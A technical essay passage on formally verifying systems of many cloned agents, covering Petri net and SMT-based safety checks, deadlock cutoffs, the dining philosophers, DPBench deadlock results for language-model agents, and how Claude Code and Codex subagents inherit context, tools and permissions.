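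If a merging worker can crash without returning the lock, the new transition removes a *merging* token and adds no tokens. It puts no new requirement on the list, so the safety property still holds. However, the *free* token is permanently lost. A coverability check cannot detect the resulting partial deadlock because it cannot require a place to be empty.

### What the search can cost

Checking the merge lock takes a few lines, but coverability is *EXPSPACE-complete* for Petri nets in general. Lipton proved the lower bound in 1976 and Rackoff the upper bound in 1978. In the worst case, any algorithm needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the net. That size depends on the number of places and transitions, not on the number of agents, which has no limit.

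*Exact reachability* is the question of whether the system can reach a state with exactly the given numbers, such as five idle workers and nothing else. This is much harder to decide than whether it can reach a state with at least those numbers. Mayr showed in 1981 that an algorithm exists, but the problem is *Ackermann-complete*. Leroux and Schmitz proved the upper bound in 2019, and two groups proved the matching lower bound in 2021. The worst-case running time grows faster than a tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height equals the size of the input. Properties are therefore better stated with "at least" than with "exactly" where possible.

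These are worst cases, and particular nets can be far easier to check. But each new local state adds a place, so a detailed agent template requires more computation to search.

### Searching with formulas instead of token counts

Places and tokens become awkward when each agent has several variables, or when the answer depends on facts that nobody knows in advance. In *SMT-based Safety Checking of Parameterized Multi-Agent Systems*, Felli, Gianola and Montali (2021) run a backward search on logical formulas. They use an *SMT solver* (satisfiability modulo theories), a program that determines whether a formula can be true under given background rules, such as the rules for equality.

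Each system has one environment and finitely many templates, with any number of agents per template. Each variable in a template has an array of unlimited length, in which cell *j* contains the value for agent *j*. "Two workers are merging" becomes a formula that is true when the cells at two different positions, *j*₁ and *j*₂, both contain "merging". A finite formula can thus describe infinitely many states, just as a minimum number of tokens can. To represent a step in which many agents act, the method first records their chosen actions in an array one after another, then updates all the cells at once.

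The search keeps one formula for the states it has already covered and another for the states it found most recently, initially the forbidden ones:

1. Ask the solver whether the second formula contains any state that the first does not. If it doesn't, the system is safe.
2. Ask the solver whether the second formula contains an initial state. If it does, the system is unsafe.
3. Add the second formula to the first, calculate a formula for all states one step earlier, and repeat.

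For what Felli and colleagues call *interleaved* systems, every answer the search gives is correct, and it finds a violation whenever one exists. If the system is safe, the search might never end. It always ends if the action conditions and forbidden states are *local*, meaning that they never relate one agent's variables to another's. For example, a local condition can require another agent to be in room C, but not to be in the same room as the agent taking the action. The proof that the search ends resembles the argument for Petri nets. It compares states by counting copies of small patterns, and shows that an endless search would contradict a result like Dickson's lemma.

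This method doesn't use cutoffs, unlike the procedure of Kouvaros and colleagues for interleaved systems. Felli and colleagues also report that their model can represent agents joining and leaving. One way to do this is to add a "not started" state, as in the rewriting of open systems.

The merge lock has to be modeled carefully because "interleaved" here still allows several agents to act in the same step. They can perform private actions at the same time, and any number of them can join a shared action that involves the environment. If "acquire" were such a shared action, two workers could take the lock together and the tool would report a violation. A lock needs another type of action, which involves the environment and exactly one agent. The companion paper, Felli, Gianola and Montali's *A SMT-based Implementation for Safety Checking of Parameterized Multi-Agent Systems*, describes this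 type.

That paper also covers *concurrent* systems, in which every agent that can take part in a shared action must do so. For these systems, the tool's "safe" answers are correct, but it may report a violation that cannot occur.

### What the experiments found

Felli and colleagues built SAFE, a modelling interface that translates agent templates into input for an existing model checker, MCMT. In one example, robots try to get from room A through room B to room C. A security system blocks the way from B to C unless a robot in room A switches it off, and it switches itself on again whenever a robot moves from A to B. Entering room C also arms a pulse that disables at least one of the robots there. Doors may be open or closed, and the tool has to consider every possibility when checking whether a working robot can remain in C after the pulse.

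The robots can reach the unwanted state only if there are at least three of them, so tests with one or two would miss it. Two robots have to wait in B while a third switches off the security system from A. The two then enter C together, and the pulse may disable only one of them. MCMT found a sequence of nine actions that leads to this state, in 56 seconds with the Z3 solver and 142 seconds with Yices.

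In the other example, an unknown number of robots attack a position defended by a cannon. They can take either of two paths, each with one waypoint, and snow may block parts of the route. MCMT found a successful attack in 1.67 seconds. Lengthening both paths to four waypoints increased the time to 15.17 seconds. Adding templates increased it much more, even though the new templates were copies of the original robot.

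| Robot templates | Robots and cannon take turns | No turn-taking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 s | 0.57 s |
| 2 | 31.05 s | 4.16 s |
| 3 | 604.85 s | 17.86 s |

With turn-taking, each extra template made the check about 19 times slower. The run with three templates made more than three million calls to Z3. If this rate held, a fourth template would bring the time to over three hours, so a system with separate templates for planners, workers, testers and reviewers could already be difficult to check. When two templates have the same rules, it is worth combining them.

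All of these timings are for unsafe systems, where the search can stop at the first violation. They give little indication of how long it would take to prove a system safe, since the search must then continue until it finds nothing new. Felli and colleagues leave a thorough experimental evaluation to future work.

### Systems in which only the numbers matter

A Petri net counts the agents in each local state. In *Logic-based Specification and Verification of Homogeneous Dynamic Multi-agent Systems*, De Masellis and Goranko (2021) instead count how many agents perform each action. In their *homogeneous* systems, all agents have the same actions available in a given state, and the next state depends only on these counts. The set of agents present can change at every step.

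The conditions for a step can add and compare the numbers of agents performing each action. In one example, the system moves from its first state to its third if more than three agents perform action 3 and at most ten agents act in total. Conditions can also require that no agent performs a given action, which an ordinary Petri net cannot do. Verification remains decidable because the system has only finitely many states and does not store the counts from one step to the next.

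De Masellis and Goranko also divide the agents into those that a supervisor controls and those it does not. This lets them express the property that a given number of controlled agents can guarantee a result against a given number of others. In the example, seven controlled agents can force the move to the third state against any five others. Four of the seven perform action 3 and three do nothing. Whatever the other five do, at least four agents perform action 3 and at most nine act in total, which meets the condition for the move.

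A property can also leave either number open, for example by stating that some number of controlled agents is enough against any number of others. In general, checking such a property is a problem in the third level of the exponential hierarchy, a class that contains every problem solvable in exponential time. If there are fixed limits on the number of actions and on the number of either controlled or uncontrolled agents, the check takes polynomial time.

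These systems cannot fully represent the merge lock, because individual agents have no states of their own. The system can record that the lock is taken, but all workers present at that point have the same available actions, so if one worker can release the lock, every other worker can too, even if it never held the lock.

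## Why is deadlock harder to exclude than a forbidden state?

The backward search for the merge lock works because a state with extra workers can do everything the smaller state can. A deadlock, however, is defined by steps that cannot happen. To recognise one, a verifier has to know that certain agents are absent, such as the worker that would give back the lock. Adding an agent may end a deadlock by supplying the one that was missing, or cause a deadlock by taking something the others need.

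### Adding an agent can create or remove a deadlock

Two small templates show both effects. In a review template, a worker is either writing or waiting for review. It can start waiting at any time, but it can return to writing only if another worker is also waiting and can review its change. A single worker therefore gets stuck after its first change. Two or more workers never deadlock, because if only one is waiting, another can start waiting, and if several are waiting, any of them can return to writing.

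In an editing template, each worker is idle, editing or testing. An idle worker can always start either activity. A busy worker can become idle if no other worker is editing or if no other worker is testing; either condition is enough. Three workers can never all be stuck. If two are editing and one is testing, for example, the tester can stop because nobody else is testing. A fourth worker makes a global deadlock possible. If two are editing and two are testing, nobody can stop, because each worker has at least one other worker editing and another testing.

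Both are guarded protocols, in which a step can depend on the states of the other agents. Außerlechner, Jacobs and Khalimov (2015), in *Tight Cutoffs for Guarded Protocols with Fairness*, study systems with one agent from a template A, such as a coordinator, and *n* workers from a template B. The number *n* stays fixed during a run, so adding a worker here means comparing two systems of different sizes. (They use "open" for agents that receive outside input, which has nothing to do with joining.)

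They prove that for systems with "some other" conditions, the irregular behaviour stops at a certain size. If all agents are stuck and there are more workers than states in the template, at least two workers must share a state. An extra worker can copy one of them and get stuck too. This frees nobody, because every agent could already see another worker in that state. So from this size on, a system that can deadlock can still deadlock after one more worker is added.

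For "all other" conditions, the extra worker can stay in its initial state until the rest are stuck, because the model assumes that an agent in that state never blocks another agent. The extra worker may still be able to move, so a global deadlock in the smaller system can become a partial deadlock in the larger one. A verifier that looks only for global deadlocks could miss the partial deadlock.

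### How many agents a deadlock check needs

Außerlechner and colleagues derive cutoffs for both kinds of system. In the table, |*B*| is the number of states in the worker template and *k* is the number of workers that a property mentions. A run is unconditionally fair if every agent moves infinitely often, and strongly fair if every agent that is infinitely often able to move also moves infinitely often.

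| Conditions on steps | Property, any run | Deadlock, any run | Property, unconditionally fair runs | Deadlock, strongly fair runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "some other" | \|*B*\| + *k* + 1 | 2\|*B*\| − 1 | 2\|*B*\| + *k* − 1 | 2\|*B*\| − 1 |
| "all other" | *k* + 1 | 2\|*B*\| − 2 (\*) | *k* + 1 (\*) | 2\|*B*\| − 2 (\*) |

The second row shows that a deadlock check can require many more workers. If a template has 50 states, three workers are enough to check that two workers never merge at once, but a deadlock check needs 98. No general formula based on |*B*| alone can give a smaller cutoff. The editing template has three states, so its cutoff is 2 × 3 − 2 = 4, and its deadlock first appears with four workers. The proof that the cutoff is tight uses templates of this kind.

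The asterisks mark restrictions. The deadlock cutoffs for "all other" systems require each condition to exclude only one state, which in effect limits the model to a single shared resource. In fair runs of these systems, every agent that is not deadlocked must also keep returning to its initial state.

The deadlock columns cover both global deadlocks and what the paper calls *local* deadlocks, in which an agent can never move again in a particular run although others keep moving. The term "local deadlock" is slightly broader than "partial deadlock" as defined here. If the worker holding the lock works forever without releasing it, a waiting worker is locally deadlocked, even though a release would free it.

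Deadlock checks also matter for proofs of progress. To prove that every waiting worker eventually merges, a verifier might consider only runs in which every agent moves infinitely often. This excludes any run with a stuck agent, so a system that always ends in a partial deadlock would pass. Außerlechner and colleagues therefore first rule out deadlocks under strong fairness, and only then assume that every agent keeps moving.

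A shared file that many agents may read but only one may write breaks the restriction to one excluded state, because a writer must wait until nobody is reading or writing. *Analyzing Guarded Protocols* (Jacobs and Sakr, 2017) provides cutoffs for some templates of this kind. It also shows that a cutoff for local deadlocks in arbitrary "all other" systems must grow at least quadratically with the size of the template.

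For "some other" systems, they obtain smaller cutoffs by counting the different conditions instead of the states. Suppose a template has 1,000 states, but the whole system has only two conditions, each naming one state. Checking a property of two workers then takes five workers instead of 1,003, and five are also enough to find local deadlocks if runs may be unfair. But the cutoff for local deadlocks in unconditionally fair runs is still 1,002, and the cutoff for global deadlocks is at least 1,000. So a large template with little communication can be easy to check for forbidden states and still require a lot of computation to check for deadlocks.

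### When agents can always join

If agents can join at any moment, as in the merge lock and the open systems of Kouvaros and colleagues, global deadlock is impossible. A join is always a possible step, even if every agent already present is stuck forever. We therefore learn nothing about a particular system of this kind by proving that it has no global deadlock.

The verifier has to look for partial deadlocks instead, and decide which steps count as progress. In the train-and-tunnel example, a train outside the tunnel can always wait, or try to approach but stay where it is. Both are steps in the model, but neither brings the train closer to the tunnel. It is useful to check whether each waiting train can still get in.

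Checking for deadlock remains hard even when we count agents. If a crash leaves the merge lock with neither a *free* nor a *merging* token, no agent can ever merge again. Coverability cannot express that both places are empty, so searching for this state is an exact reachability problem, which takes far more computation than coverability in the worst case.

### The train that leaves inside the tunnel

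An agent does not have to crash to cause such a partial deadlock. In the model of Kouvaros and colleagues, a departure removes one agent and changes nothing else, and the rules for trains and the controller then lead to the following run:

1. Trains 1 and 2 join. Both are outside, and the light is green.
2. Train 1 approaches while train 2 waits, so train 1 moves to "entering".
3. Train 1 enters the tunnel, and the light turns red.
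4. Train 1 leaves the system. The light stays red.

The light turns green only when a train performs *exit*, which only a train in the tunnel can do. Before entering, a train must approach while the controller performs *go*, but the controller performs only *stop* while the light is red. So no train can enter the tunnel or turn the light green.

After step 4, the light is red and all trains are outside, and this remains true after every later step. A train that waits or approaches stays outside, a new train starts outside, and a departing train changes neither the light nor the other trains. So no train ever enters the tunnel, however many join later.

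The two safety properties that MCMAS-OP confirmed still hold because no train is in the tunnel. Proving mutual exclusion therefore does not rule out this failure.

When Kouvaros and colleagues checked whether a red light always turns green again, the property failed because of such departures. But under the rules of their written example, it would fail even without departures, because a train in the tunnel may choose *wait* forever. The light *can* still turn green while a train is waiting in the tunnel, but not after that train has left the system. Their specification language cannot express whether a run exists in which the light turns green.

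For the merge lock, the corresponding event is a worker ending its session without deleting its lock file. The designer can give the lock a time limit so that another worker can take it once it expires. But if the first worker was only slow, it might merge at the same time as its successor. To keep the safety property, the program the lock protects must also reject merges from workers whose lock has expired.

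### Identical agents can block each other forever

Even if no agent crashes or leaves, agents can block each other because they all behave the same way. The standard example is Dijkstra's dining philosophers. Several philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the left fork and wait for the right one, nobody ever eats.

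Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, asked whether a better program could prevent this under two constraints. First, there is no central process or memory, so only the two philosophers next to a fork can access it. Second, all philosophers follow the same program and start in the same state, and all forks start with the same stored value. Lehmann and Rabin call a system deadlock-free if, whenever a philosopher is hungry, some philosopher later eats. A system can therefore fail to meet this definition through livelock as well as deadlock.

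They prove that no deterministic program passes. In their proof, the philosophers act in rounds, each taking one indivisible action in turn. All start in the same state, so in the first round they all do the same thing, for example reach for the left fork. Each reaches for a different fork, so the actions do not interfere and have the same result for everyone. The philosophers therefore end the round in the same state as one another. If one philosopher obtained both forks, all of them would, but *n* philosophers would need 2*n* forks and there are only *n*. Putting down the first fork and trying again does not help, because everyone puts it down in one round and picks it up again in another.

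This symmetry can cause a system to fail, but it also makes the system easier to verify, because a counter abstraction can use it to treat agents as interchangeable.

A coin toss is enough to break the symmetry. In Lehmann and Rabin's algorithm, a hungry philosopher does the following:

1. Choose left or right at random.
2. Wait until the fork on that side is free, then pick it up.
3. If the other fork is free, take it and eat. Otherwise put down the first fork and return to step 1.

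With probability one, some hungry philosopher eventually eats. This holds even if an adversary decides who acts next and knows the results of all past coin tosses, as long as every philosopher gets to act infinitely often. However, the adversary can make all but one of the philosophers starve. A second version, in which philosophers signal that they are hungry and neighbours record who ate last, ensures with probability one that every hungry philosopher eventually eats.

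A system that is guaranteed to make progress eventually may still take a long time to do so. *Randomised Dining Philosophers*, a case study for the probabilistic model checker PRISM, cites a bound by Lynch, Saias and Segala. If no hungry philosopher waits more than one time unit for a chance to act, somebody starts to eat within 13 time units with probability at least 1/8. If nobody does, the same bound applies again, so the chance that nobody has started after 260 time units is at most about 7%.

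*On the generalized dining philosophers problem* (Herescu and Palamidessi, 2001) shows that these algorithms can fail when the philosophers and forks are connected in arbitrary ways, and proposes an alternative that uses random priorities. Software agents that share files rarely form a ring, so a designer cannot assume that the original guarantee applies to them.

Random choice also fits poorly with treating the language model as an unrestricted chooser, because an unrestricted model allows a run in which everyone chooses left every time. Such a run has probability zero if the coins are fair, so the proof of progress depends on the probabilities, which nobody knows in advance for a language model.

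A fixed order of resources avoids this problem. Suppose the forks have different numbers and every philosopher picks up the lower-numbered fork first. In a circle of waiting philosophers, each would hold one fork and wait for a higher-numbered one held by the next philosopher. The numbers would then keep rising all the way around the circle, which is impossible. This argument works for any number of agents in any layout, and new clones can follow the same rule unchanged. The rule does not contradict Lehmann and Rabin's theorem, which assumes that all forks start with the same value.

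Making every agent take resources in the same order prevents circular waits without giving up the symmetry that the proofs use. If there are two locks, "code" and "tests", and every worker takes "code" first, the workers are still interchangeable and counting them still works. But if odd-numbered workers took "tests" first, swapping an odd worker with an even one would change what can happen next.

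### Language models as philosophers

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests whether language-model agents deadlock in this way. Each agent sees its two forks and how many meals it has eaten, and chooses one of four actions: grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release whatever it holds, or wait. An agent that has both forks at the end of a step eats automatically and returns them. Episodes last at most 30 steps. The agents either all choose at once or act one after another.

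The table shows how often groups of five agents deadlocked, as the benchmark defines it, with 95% confidence intervals. All five models date from 2025. The last row is for a program that picks random actions.

| Agent | Episodes per mode | All choose at once | One after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% (11.2–46.9) | 0% (0–16.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% (34.2–74.2) | 60% (38.7–78.1) |
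| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% (48.1–85.5) | 25% (11.2–46.9) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0% (0–11.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% (74.4–96.5) | 0% (0–11.4) |
| Random actions | 30 | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0% (0–11.4) |

When all agents chose at once, random actions had the lowest deadlock rate, although the interval overlaps with GPT-5.2's. This fits Lehmann and Rabin's result, since five copies of one model with nearly the same input often make the same choice. The models' answers are somewhat random, but apparently not enough to work like a coin toss.

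Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with all agents still choosing at once.

| Change | Episodes | Deadlock rate |
|---|---|---|
| none (five agents, default prompt) | 30 | 90% (74.4–96.5) |
| prompt without a stated goal | 20 | 100% (83.9–100) |
| one round of messages before each action | 30 | 86.7% (70.3–94.7) |
| three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% (0–16.1) |
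| five rounds of messages | 20 | 5% (0.9–23.6) |
| memory of the last five steps | 20 | 90% (69.9–97.2) |
| prompt to predict what the neighbours will do | 20 | 5% (0.9–23.6) |
| prompt to wait sometimes before grabbing | 20 | 0% (0–16.1) |
| prompt with an order for grabbing forks | 20 | 0% (0–16.1) |
| ten agents instead of five | 30 | 10% (3.5–25.6) |

One round of messages made little difference, perhaps because agents that plan the same action also announce the same plan. With three rounds, the agents could read each other's plans and revise them. They then did what they had announced 76.2% of the time, and the group ate about four times as many meals per step as with one round. This took four to five times as many calls to the model. The ordering prompt needed no extra calls and produced more meals (0.733 per step, compared with 0.557).

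Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents coordinate. Their data support the claim about the protocol better than the claim about capability. Changing the protocol clearly had a large effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they tested most of the changes only on that model. Under the same protocol, the rate still ranged from 25% to 90% across models.

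### What DPBench counts as a deadlock

The benchmark records a deadlock when, at the end of any step, the agents hold all the forks and none has two. This state is dangerous, but it is neither a global nor a partial deadlock by the definitions used here, because every agent can still release its fork.

Lehmann and Rabin's randomised philosophers could fail this test too. If five of them make their first choice at the same time, the chance that all choose the same side is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16. In that case they would hold all five forks, and the benchmark would record a deadlock, even though the algorithm is deadlock-free with probability one.

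The same calculation suggests why larger groups do better. For ten philosophers, the chance that all choose the same side is 1 in 512, so deadlock becomes less likely as the table grows, even if the agents coordinate no better. The random program's deadlock rate fell from 13.3% with five agents to 0% with ten, although each agent ate about as often as before (0.061 and 0.059 meals per step). For Gemini 2.5 Flash, meals per agent rose from 0.029 to 0.111 per step, so at least part of its improvement may come from better coordination.

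Like a test for global deadlock, a test that checks whether agents hold every fork can miss a deadlock among only some of them. If ten agents sat at two separate tables of five, everyone at one table could be stuck while a fork at the other was free, and a test covering all ten forks would not detect it.

Timeouts complicate the results further. The paper also counts an episode as a deadlock if it ends before all agents have eaten a target number of meals. This rule explains most of Claude Opus 4.5's 60% deadlock rate when agents act one after another, because its agents often chose to wait until time ran out. But the rule does not fit the other results in that mode. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a reported deadlock rate of 0%, although its five agents together averaged 0.057 meals per step, or about 1.7 meals per 30-step episode. In many episodes some agents cannot have eaten at all, so the 0% rate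 does not show that the agents completed their task.

The environment is also less symmetric than Hasan and BusiReddyGari claim. If two agents reach for the same fork, the one with the lower number always gets it, so swapping two agents can change the outcome. Each agent's prompt also contains its own name, which could in principle influence its choice. The tie-break does not prevent the classic deadlock, because when every agent reaches left, no two reach for the same fork. But it settles conflicts when some agents reach left and others reach right, so the measured rates might change if the winner were random.

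The rule in the ordering prompt supports a stronger conclusion than the 20 episodes run with it. Even-numbered agents take the right fork first, and odd-numbered agents take the left. Agents 0 and 1 therefore both start with the fork between them, so they cannot both hold their first fork at once. Since no agent takes its second fork before its first, the agents can never reach the state where each holds exactly one fork. This holds for any group of two or more agents that follow the rule. However, the prompt cannot guarantee that they will, and 20 episodes without a deadlock are still compatible with a deadlock rate of up to 16%. A program that rejected every grab in the wrong order would make that state unreachable, whatever the model chose.

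## Are clones still interchangeable when their memory, tools or permissions differ?

The counting methods and most of the cutoff proofs assume that agents are interchangeable, meaning that they can swap names and states without changing which steps the system can take next. Clones soon begin to differ. For example, one may have read a failing test log that another hasn't, or one may be able to run shell commands while another can only read files. Clones are still interchangeable if only their states differ, however much, but not if they follow different rules, even for a single action.

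### States and rules

Under Kouvaros and Lomuscio's definition, agents built from the same template differ only in their labels. To build agent 5, they attach a 5 to the template's states and to the actions that an agent performs alone. Agent 5 may perform an action in a state exactly when the template may.

Suppose worker 1 is merging and worker 2 is idle. Worker 1 can release the lock and worker 2 cannot, so their options differ. If they swap names and states, the reverse is true. Interchangeability requires only that the options move with the states in this way.

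Now suppose workers 1 and 2 are idle, a third worker is merging, and only worker 2's rules allow it to take a lock that is already in use. Worker 2 can then take the lock. Swapping workers 1 and 2 should give a matching step in which worker 1 takes it, but worker 1's rules don't allow that step, so no single template describes both workers.

Models of language-model agents often assume that the agents have less in common. Ji and colleagues, for example, give each agent its own function, which turns the agent's context and the latest results into its next calls and its reply. These functions can differ between agents. Before counting such agents, a verifier has to show that they follow the same rules, at least for everything the formal model includes.

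That last condition permits harmless differences. If only one worker has a web-search tool, its full rules differ from the others', but a search does not change who is merging or whether the lock is free. A model that records only those facts has the same steps for every worker, so the workers are interchangeable in it. This is enough for a proof, provided the model still allows everything the real workers can do.

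### Memory

Suppose each worker remembers whether its last test run passed, and the program behind the lock accepts only workers whose tests passed. Two idle workers may now have different options, but they still follow the same rules. The verifier can therefore still count them, keeping separate totals for idle workers that passed and idle workers that failed.

Adding ten yes-or-no facts to a template with two states, "idle" and "merging", gives it 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 states. In a guarded protocol with "some other" conditions, this would raise the cutoff for deadlock checks from 3 workers to 4,095.

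Agents with unlimited memory are still interchangeable, but each has infinitely many possible states. In Ji and colleagues' model, every transition adds the agent's latest calls and reply to its context, and none removes anything. An agent whose memory can hold two arbitrarily large numbers can run a two-counter machine on its own, so no general algorithm can verify even systems with one such agent. The backward search is also no longer guaranteed to finish, because Dickson's lemma applies only to a fixed, finite number of places.

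Real context windows are limited, but the limit is too high to help with verification. With 100,000 possible tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes), a context of 200,000 tokens can hold 10¹˒⁰⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ different texts.

Verifiers therefore leave out most of the text. *AgentVerify* (2026), a preprint on checking language-model agents, assigns each recorded event to one of roughly 120 states. Each state records the event's category (such as memory or tool use), the operation, and the tool or memory address involved. A database write leads to the same state whatever the agent writes. Omitting the text loses little in a safety proof that assumes the language model could pick any permitted action, because the text only influences which one it picks. However, the formal model must keep anything the surrounding program checks, such as the test result above.

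Some agents store each other's names in memory. According to Anthropic, for example, a Claude Code agent that can send messages may start with a list of the other named agents in the session. Agents that store names remain interchangeable if the program only tests whether two names are equal, as with a lock that stores its holder's name. In an open system, however, every new agent gets a new identity number, so even a memory with room for one name has infinitely many possible values.

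Claude Code's persistent memory is a different case because all agents built from the same template can read and change it. It is a directory named after the template, and in a formal model it is part of the environment, like the lock. A new agent's instructions include up to the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the directory's main file, so two clones that start an hour apart may begin with different text. They can still have the same initial state if the model treats reading the directory as their first step. The verifier can treat the creator's task message the same way, as something the new agent receives after it joins.

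### Fresh clones and full copies

In Kouvaros and colleagues' model, every agent that joins is a fresh clone. A full copy also gets a new identity, but it starts in its parent's state, which may include a claim to a shared resource.

If a worker copies itself in full while it holds the merge lock, two workers are merging at once, as the backward search found. They follow the same rules and are in the same state, so they are interchangeable, and counting them still gives the right answer. The proof of mutual exclusion fails because it depends on every new worker starting idle. It requires that the total number of *free* and *merging* tokens never exceed one, and the copy raises that total to two.

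The simple argument for a cutoff of two deleted every worker except the two that merge at the same time. Full copies also break this argument, because a deleted worker may be the parent whose state a remaining worker copied. We would have to trace each remaining worker back through its parents.

A lock that records its holder's identity stops the copy from merging. But the copy's conversation still records that it took the lock, so it may try to release it when it finishes. If the program accepts a release from anyone, the lock becomes free while the parent is still merging, and a third worker can take it. The program must therefore check the caller's identity for releases as well as merges. If the lock is a text file in a shared folder, any agent that can delete files there can release it.

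The original proof would apply if the program treated every copy as idle, whatever its conversation contains. Copying would then have the same effect in the model as starting a fresh worker.

Some agents start with only part of their creator's conversation, which puts them between a fresh clone and a full copy. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, a creator can pass on all of its conversation, only the most recent turns or nothing, according to *Codex CLI MultiAgentV2*, an unofficial guide (Vaughan, 2026). A call shown on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, passes on three turns. The resulting copy has a record of the lock if the parent took it two turns ago, but may have no record that the lock is in use if the parent took it ten turns ago. A model that covers both cases must let the new agent start in any of several states.

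An inherited conversation can also contain instructions meant for the parent. jif-oai writes in the Codex change note *Add MultiAgentV2 root and subagent context hints* that a copied agent could receive outdated or conflicting guidance this way. The change gives the main agent one set of startup instructions and the agents it creates another. Vaughan recommends passing on no conversation turns when the new agent is a specialist, and all of them only when it continues exactly the same task.

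### One worker with different tools

To see what a difference in tools can do, suppose that merging also requires a test server that only one worker can use at a time. Every worker takes the merge lock first, then the server, and releases both when it finishes. The fixed order rules out circular waits, as it does for the philosophers' numbered forks, so this system cannot deadlock, however many workers it has.

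Now the coordinator adds one agent from another template. Its merging tool reserves the test server first and then requests the merge lock.

| Step | Merge lock | Test server |
|---|---|---|
| the coordinator starts worker 1 and the newcomer | free | free |
| worker 1 takes the merge lock | worker 1 | free |
| the newcomer takes the test server | worker 1 | newcomer |

Worker 1 now waits for the server, which the newcomer holds, and the newcomer waits for the lock, which worker 1 holds, so neither can proceed. The deadlock is partial because the coordinator can still start workers, but every ordinary worker it adds gets stuck at the merge lock. If the coordinator could not add workers, the deadlock would be global.

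Testing each template separately would not reveal the deadlock. Any number of ordinary workers can run together safely, as can any number of newcomers, because all agents of the same kind use the same order. The deadlock can occur only when the system contains at least one of each kind. A counter abstraction that combined both kinds into a single "idle" count and applied the ordinary workers' rules to everyone would wrongly show the system to be deadlock-free.

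Giving every worker in the model the tools of both kinds can also lead to a wrong conclusion about deadlock. The model then over-approximates the real system, so a safety proof for the model also holds for the real system. A proof of deadlock-freedom may not hold, because an agent that would be stuck in the real system may be able to continue in the model by using a tool it has only there.

A missing tool can be as harmful as an extra one. A single worker that can take the merge lock but lacks the tool to release it can block all the others.

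### One worker with an extra permission

After a crash, a lock may remain taken although nobody is using it. A designer might therefore add a supervisor with permission to force the lock open. This repairs the partial deadlock, but it also makes the following run possible:

| Step | Lock | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| the coordinator starts workers 1 and 2 and the supervisor | free | nobody |
| worker 1 takes the lock | taken | worker 1 |
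| the supervisor forces the lock open | free | worker 1 |
| worker 2 takes the lock | taken | workers 1 and 2 |

Worker 1 was only slow, but the supervisor could not tell that from the lock. Both agents that end up merging at the same time are ordinary workers that followed their rules. So a verifier cannot leave the supervisor out of the property and prove only that two *ordinary* workers never merge at the same time, because the supervisor's permission makes that false too.

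If every worker had this permission, they would all be interchangeable again, and counting them would correctly reveal the violation. With a single supervisor, someone might build the model from the ordinary worker template and get a proof that is valid for the model but doesn't apply to the running system.

How much the supervisor complicates verification depends on how the system assigns the permission. If it belongs to a role, there are finitely many kinds of agent, and agents with the same role are interchangeable, so the verifier can count supervisors and workers separately. In Ji and colleagues' access-control system, for example, agents and tools have security labels, and the rules refer to those labels. Ten yes-or-no labels allow at most 1,024 combinations, however many agents join. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes three built-in permission profiles for Codex: read-only commands,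 writing in the project and temporary folders, and access without local restrictions. Users can define more.

Permissions for particular agents vary more in their effect:

- "Only the worker that took the lock may release it" depends on identity, but it treats all identities alike, so the workers stay interchangeable.
- "Worker 7 may force the lock open" singles out one agent. The others are still interchangeable with each other.
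- If every new agent receives its own list of files it may change, the number of different rule sets can grow with the number of agents. There may then be no two agents that the verifier can safely count together.

### What Claude Code and Codex pass to a new agent

In practice, a new agent's rules come partly from its definition file, partly from its creator and partly from the session's settings. The table draws on Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *Subagents* and, for the Codex conversation, Vaughan's guide.

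| | Claude Code, ordinary new agent | Claude Code, fork | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | its own instructions and a task message, usually with project instructions and the repository's status | the creator's whole conversation | its own instructions and all, some or none of the creator's turns |
| Tools | those its file lists, or all that created agents may have; fewer built-in tools in the background | the same as its creator's | connections to external tool servers come from the creator unless its file sets them |
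| Permissions | the main conversation's mode, which its file can change only in some cases | the main conversation's mode | the creator's current restrictions; its file can set others, but choices the user makes during the session take priority |
| Model | the one named in the call, in its file or in a session setting, otherwise the creator's | the creator's | the one named in its file, otherwise the creator's |

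The creator of an ordinary new agent passes it only the task message, according to Anthropic's guide for developers who build their own agents. In recent versions of Claude Code, the language model can by default start a fork, which is a full copy, without the user asking for one.

Two agents from the same file may follow different rules. In Claude Code, an agent that runs in the background loses some built-in tools it would have in the foreground, even if its file lists them. Claude Code normally reports no error unless this leaves the agent with no tools. If a lost tool were the one that releases a shared resource, a background agent could block the system even if the foreground agents had passed every test.

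Permissions can also differ between agents created from the same file. Codex applies the user's latest permission choices whenever it starts an agent, so agents started before and after the user changes those choices may have different permissions. In Claude Code, by contrast, if a user answers a background agent's request with a lasting approval, the approval covers the whole session, including the main conversation. It therefore changes what is allowed in the agents' shared environment, not just for the agent that asked.

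An agent's position in the tree also affects what it can do. Anthropic now gives the default depth limit as three levels of created agents below the main conversation, down from five. An ordinary agent at the lowest level has no tool for creating others, and a fork can never start another fork, so even a fork has slightly different options from its parent. A verifier can include an agent's depth and whether it is a fork in the agent's state, which adds only a few values if the depth limit is fixed.

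Changes to the definition files are harder to model. Claude Code usually detects a new or edited file within seconds and uses it for the next agent, mid-session. The language model can also write these files. A name like "code-reviewer" may therefore refer to different rules at different times, and a run can introduce templates that did not exist when the verifier checked the system. Updates to Claude Code can have a similar effect. According to an older version of Anthropic's *sub agents* documentation, an agent whose file named no model ran on Sonnet by default, but it now normally runs on its creator's model.

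A template includes both the definition file and the relevant settings, so a proof for finitely many templates applies only if these stay fixed or if the model already includes every version that might appear.

### When copies make different choices

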